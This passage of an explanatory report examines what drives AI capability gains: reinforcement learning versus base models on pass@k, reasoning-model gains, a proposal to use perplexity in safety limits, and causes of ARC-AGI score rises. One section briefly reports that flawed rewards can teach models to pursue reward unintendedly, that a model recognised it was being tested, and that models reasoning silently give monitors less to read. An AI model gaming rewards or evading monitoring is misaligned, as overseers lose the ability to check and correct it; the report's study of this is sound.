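| Chance of solving A on one attempt | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of solving B on one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is ten times as accurate on one attempt, but the base model does better over 256.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. It compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, coding and problems that involved images. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment,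 training raised the success rate for a single attempt on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

A model given hundreds of attempts might guess some right answers, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid working. Guessing is even less likely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

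They concluded that training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not give them new ways to reason. On this view, reinforcement learning saves test-time compute, much as a better evaluation function lets a chess program find a move with less search.

In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many attempts a base model with 7 billion parameters needs to match the version trained with reinforcement learning. They tested 24 ways of sampling answers to MATH-500, giving both models the same number of attempts but not necessarily the same number of tokens. With one, two or four attempts, the base model never matched the trained version. It did so under two of the 24 methods with eight attempts, and under 13 with 16.

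Pass@k can overstate how useful those extra attempts are, because it counts a problem as solved even if nobody knows which answer is correct. If a base model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 256 attempts will produce on average two or three correct answers and more than 250 wrong ones. A programmer with good tests can find the correct ones, but a majority vote probably won't. For anyone without a reliable checker, better accuracy on the first attempt is a gain even if pass@256 falls.

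### Can training widen what a model can solve?

Other researchers dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites work by Wen and colleagues, who argued that many of the correct answers base models reached only after many attempts were guesses, and that trained models stayed ahead once a verifier filtered the answers. In the paper's own test on the 2025 AIME, the trained model Polaris-4B-Preview stayed ahead of the model it started from, Qwen3-4B, as the number of attempts grew.

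Qwen3-4B caught up only when the researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Each model then failed on three problems, two of which were the same. A test at one temperature may therefore underestimate what a base model can do.

The length of training also matters. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve tasks that its base model had failed even after many attempts. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually overtake the base model, so this result limits their conclusion more than it contradicts their measurements.

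*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training may not help with the hardest problems. If all eight of the model's solutions to a problem are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Each solution's advantage, which depends on the difference between its reward and the average, is then also 0, so the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem.

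To get around this, Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a stronger teacher model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A small amount of outside help can therefore greatly change what the training achieves. Because the teacher supplied new methods, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have discovered them alone.

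Distillation relies on a teacher much more heavily than reinforcement learning does. Developers collect long written solutions from a strong reasoning model and train a smaller model to imitate them. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at every k they tested. In DeepSeek's own comparison, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved 72.6 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems at the first attempt after distillation, and 47 per cent after reinforcement learning.

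Like Stockfish's small network, a distilled model can look very efficient if nobody counts the computation used to train its teacher and generate its training examples.

### How large is the gain?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-R1 scores 6.6 points higher on it than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built from the same base. In July 2025 the version of Qwen3-235B that wrote long reasoning scored 5.7 points higher than the version that didn't. The best non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year, so in each case adding reasoning raised the score by roughly as much as a year of other progress.

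Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, 8 more than before. The faster rise isn't all due to reasoning, because developers also changed the base models and their training data.

Another way to express the gain is as equivalent training compute, the extra computation an ordinary model would need in training to reach the same score. Epoch AI's researchers made such estimates in 2025 and concluded that on some benchmarks reasoning models were probably as large an algorithmic advance as the transformer. But this measure leaves out the computation used to answer questions. A reasoning model may match an ordinary model trained with ten times as much compute, yet use ten times as many tokens per question.

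Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate the effects of better training and longer computation in essays published in 2025. He looked at how much a reasoning model gained over its predecessor when both wrote answers of similar length, and credited that part to training. He credited the further gain from longer answers to test-time compute. This further gain made up roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the total, depending on the benchmark.

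Ord also compared OpenAI's two charts for o1 and found that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking. An improvement that required 100 times as much thinking would therefore need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Early reinforcement learning runs were so small compared with pretraining, however, that developers could increase them many times over at modest cost.

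Ord's split between training and longer answers depends on the order in which they change, as hardware's share does in chess. He first credits training with the gain at a fixed answer length, then credits the rest to longer answers. The opposite order would start by letting the base model write more. Zhang and colleagues' base model used less than half of its available tokens, so a higher limit would probably have done little, and almost all of the later gain would go to training. A Shapley split would fall between these two results, but much of the improvement comes from an interaction, because training makes the longer answers useful.

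The amount of training also affects which method looks best. In "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study this. As they added training computation, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off at a ceiling. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped the model reach it sooner. A method that does better than another in a short training run can therefore do worse in a long one, so small experiments are an uncertain guide to what caused gains in the largest models.

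### Would perplexity measure the right thing?

This question became important for AI policy in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that laboratories use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, a laboratory would agree not to train models past a certain level until it could understand and monitor their behaviour well enough.

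Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like" and gives "chocolate" some probability of coming next. The evaluator takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averages the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. If the probabilities for three tokens are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is

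(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77

Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on part of the company's own code. He argued that other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training the model to predict. Yue and colleagues similarly hold that a base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

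Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the exchange by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability scores are from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

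| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning, but o3 also reasoned at much greater length, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. They do show that better prediction wasn't the main cause. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

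Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 on the company's test, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their figures aren't comparable. Among DeepMind's Go networks, too, better prediction didn't always mean better play.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's curve that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning. That no longer holds for 2026, because Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Capability scores haven't accelerated nearly as much, according to 机器之心, so even large changes in loss don't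 translate into capability at a fixed rate.

The curve may be misleading. Ord suspected that its shape was partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

机器之心 reports two further objections from Kaplan. A developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for instance by changing the final stage of pretraining. Customers also don't buy a model for its loss, whereas a developer that lowered the model's scores on useful tasks would have to make a worse product or lie about it.

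He also feared that a limit on loss would push laboratories toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Faults in the rewards can teach a model to pursue reward in ways its developers didn't intend. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the one with the strongest pretraining. Kaplan called this result preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

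OpenAI found that models with lower loss could complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and was concerned that this would give human monitors less to read. Kaplan accepted this risk but thought better pretraining would also improve the models used as monitors. He proposed tracking loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research.

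Limits on training compute have a similar problem. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating the most advanced models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding the threshold, though it would still need a great deal of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

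## What made ARC-AGI scores rise?

ARC-AGI is a family of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. For years language models scored close to zero on the first version, even as they grew thousands of times larger. At the end of 2024 one of them scored higher than the average person. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that now runs the tests, usually publishes the cost and conditions of each result along with the score, so we can list much of what changed between results. However, the companies that build the models do not disclose some of the most important changes.

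### Finding the rule

Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, each digit stands for a colour, 0 is an empty cell, and a slash starts a new row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 |
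| Example 2 | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 4 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 4 0 |
| Test | 0 0 5 / 6 0 0 / 0 0 7 | ? |

Coloured cells fall down their column and pile up, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 6 0 7. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30. The tasks need only what young children know about objects, shapes and counting. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up ordinary language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method stayed around 34 per cent. The models themselves did much worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0 in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5 per cent in 2024 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that ordinary models retrieve and blend patterns from their training data,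 which helps little when the rule is new.

Some ordinary models did better than others, though. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, ARC Prize found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 per cent and answered as quickly as GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 18 per cent but took 14 times as long.

The winner of the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, scored 20 per cent by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and 49 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one entry. In the 2024 contest, the winning team reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each task before the model answers.

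### o3 in December 2024

That December, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at two levels of computation. The "semi-private" tasks in the table are unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send them to a company's system to test its model.

| | Low computation | High computation |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
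| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per semi-private task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

For comparison, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the average person's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 as 76 per cent.

The high setting used about 172 times as much computation and gained 11.8 points, roughly five points for each tenfold increase. With only 100 tasks, that gain is about twice its standard error, but the score on the 400 public tasks also rose. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample (total tokens divided by the number of samples), so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

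The dollar figures are less reliable than the token counts because ARC Prize estimates costs from retail prices and has revised them twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the original figure of $6,677 for the 400 public tasks at the low setting, or about $17 each. Chollet and colleagues later put the semi-private runs at $200 and $20,000 per task, although the computation had not changed.

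### A new method, or computation and practice?

Chollet thought o3 worked in a new way. He wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning while another model judged them, perhaps much as AlphaZero's tree search explores moves. He called this speculation because OpenAI hadn't explained how o3 worked.

The guess about tree search remains unconfirmed. The first part of his claim is better supported, since OpenAI's later figures show almost the same loss for o3 as for GPT-4o.

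But OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 per cent of the public training tasks. This may have taught the model the format and the kinds of rule that tend to come up. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so we don't know how many points it added. It wasn't cheating, because those tasks exist for training and the test used different ones.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a system can succeed on ARC-AGI by exploiting the tasks' fixed structure, since each task has a single correct answer and a simplest rule that produces it. The brute-force results from 2020 support this argument, as does a remark in Chollet's analysis that a large ensemble of low-compute contest programs could already score 81 per cent.

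The two-budget test doesn't settle the dispute, because even at the low setting the model wrote 56,000 tokens per attempt. The test measures what more attempts add to a model that already reasons at great length. Measuring what the long reasoning added would have required making the same model answer briefly. Chollet and his critics could both be right, since a new method may be needed for a large compute budget to help.

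The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower than the earlier version's 76 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41 per cent at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, with less test-time compute, no direct training on ARC tasks, the ability to read images, and extra tuning for chat. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop. The model also returned no answer on seven of the 100 tasks at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong.

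At high effort the released model answered only 37 tasks and got 82 per cent of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the tasks the model answered first tended to be the easy ones.

### From 3 to 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. In one task the solver has to stack shapes at the side of the grid determined by the colour of their outlines. The released o3 scored 3 per cent, which Chollet and colleagues treat as noise. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

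Higher spending per task doesn't explain the early part of this rise. In December 2025 ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent and $2.20 per task, compared with $2.52 for o3. A dollar may have bought more computation by then, but probably not enough to explain the 35-point gain.

The annual contest gives a cleaner comparison because it fixes the hardware. Entries in 2025 had four modest GPUs, 12 hours and no internet access, and the winner scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner scored 91.25 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry that year, which had the same four GPUs and 12 hours. As in Hsu's games with a slowed chess chip, a faster machine can't explain the better result.

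Training compute might explain much of the rise. The 2025 winner used a model with 4 billion parameters. Frieder started from an open model with 176 billion parameters, which someone else had paid to train, and compressed it to fit. His system scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, and he attributes the score to many complementary choices in design, training and inference rather than any single one.

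Some much smaller systems did surprisingly well. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 7 million parameters that scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network. It searches for short rules with the help of hand-written pattern-matchers, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Modest scores evidently don't require a large language model, though no system this small has come near 90 per cent.

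Practice on similar tasks is the hardest cause to rule out. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's usual mapping of numbers to colours, which the prompt never mentioned. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also believes that leading models have trained, deliberately or not, on enough similar tasks to need much less reasoning on new ones. Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't prevent this, because a laboratory can generate millions of similar ones and check the answers automatically.

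### The harness on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with simple games. A model sees a grid and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. For each level it completes, its score is roughly

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

so a model that needs twice as many moves as a typical successful person gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. At launch the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent.

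ARC Prize studied 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed scores below 1 per cent to three kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

In July OpenAI found that changing the harness also raised scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. More computation can't explain the gain, because the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI didn't report separate scores for the two settings,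 so it is unclear how much each contributed.

A more elaborate harness did better still. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which the model writes code to simulate the game, checks its predictions and keeps a memory. Putting its results beside those from the standard harness gives a table much like the four ratings in chess:

| | Standard harness | NVIDIA's harness | Gain from the harness |
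|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 0.4% | 50.2% | about 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 85.1% | 72 |
| Gain from the model | about 13 | 35 | |

The harness accounts for 59 per cent of the total gain if it changes before the model and 85 per cent if it changes after, because the newer model gained more from the better harness. These shares are approximate, since the 0.4 per cent figure seems to come from a different set of games.

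NVIDIA's figures may not hold for unseen games, because anyone designing a harness can study the public ones. In an earlier test by the ARC Prize Foundation, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another.

ARC Prize's hidden games avoid that problem. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives September 2026 results for one model at six levels of reasoning effort. A "provider adapter" keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI did in July. The reported costs are for the whole run.

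| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Someone who tested only with the standard harness would conclude that reasoning effort matters enormously. With the adapter, it seems to make almost no difference, partly because the scores have no room left to rise. The odd result for low effort may be chance, since ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages.

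ARC Prize also noticed that Astra wrote compact, code-like notes about each game's rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) took this as vindication of his long-standing argument for symbolic models of the world, but complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works. Nobody has measured how much the notes raised Astra's score. Other models write similar but less precise notes.

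In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter, again according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard harness, or 81.2 per cent in Faisal's account of the December results. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent on the standard harness and 97.5 per cent with an adapter. Fable therefore leads Astra on the standard harness, although Astra's best score is higher.

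Which harness is fairer depends on what the score is for. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way, and because a truly general system shouldn't need special help. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use. Chollet told The Decoder that general-purpose settings were fair if testers reported them along with the cost, though he saw "a potential parity issue" between companies.

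### What changed each time

The table lists the main comparisons. "Not matched" means that nobody held computation equal.

| Comparison | Score | Base model | Reasoning training | Computation per task | Harness | Exposure to similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: GPT-4o to o3 preview | 5% to 75.7% | Undisclosed | Added | Far more | Six samples per task | Trained on 75% of public training tasks |
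| ARC-AGI-1: o3 preview, low to high | 75.7% to 87.5% | Same | Same | 172 times as much | 1,024 samples per task | Same |
| ARC-AGI-1: o3 preview to released o3 | 75.7% to 53% | Different, details undisclosed | Undisclosed | Less | Undisclosed | No direct training |
| ARC-AGI-2: released o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% to 37.6% | Different | Undisclosed | Similar cost | None | Undisclosed |
| ARC-AGI-2: Gemini 3 Pro, alone to Poetiq's harness | 31% to 54% | Same | Same | 38 times the cost | Changed | Same model, harness built for such tasks |
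| ARC-AGI-2: Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 37.6% to 95.8% | Different | Undisclosed | Not matched | None | Undisclosed |
| ARC-AGI-3: Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.5% to 70.3% | Different | Undisclosed | Not matched | Similar | Undisclosed |
| ARC-AGI-3: GPT-5.6 Sol, two settings | 13.3% to 38.3% | Same | Same | A sixth of the output tokens | Changed | Same |
| ARC-AGI-3: GPT-6.2 Astra, standard to adapter | 70.3% to 100% | Same | Same | Not matched | Changed | Same |

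Comparing the o3 preview at two budgets comes closest to isolating a single cause, the number of attempts. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra each show how a harness affects one model, but a harness combines several settings. The size of the gain from a harness also depends on training. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and a model trained differently might benefit less.

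Gemini 3 Pro's score also rose with a harness, built by the company Poetiq, but the cost per task rose too, from $0.81 to $31, so the extra computation may explain some of the improvement. A fair test would also run the model without the harness at $31 per task, for instance by generating many answers and taking a vote.

The comparisons between different models contain the largest gains and most of the undisclosed entries. Price and hardware limits can rule out extra test-time compute as the main cause of some of these gains, but they can't show how much came from a better base model, better reasoning training, or practice on similar puzzles. The missing experiment is to train the same model with and without ARC-like tasks and test both versions at the same budget, which only the companies could do.
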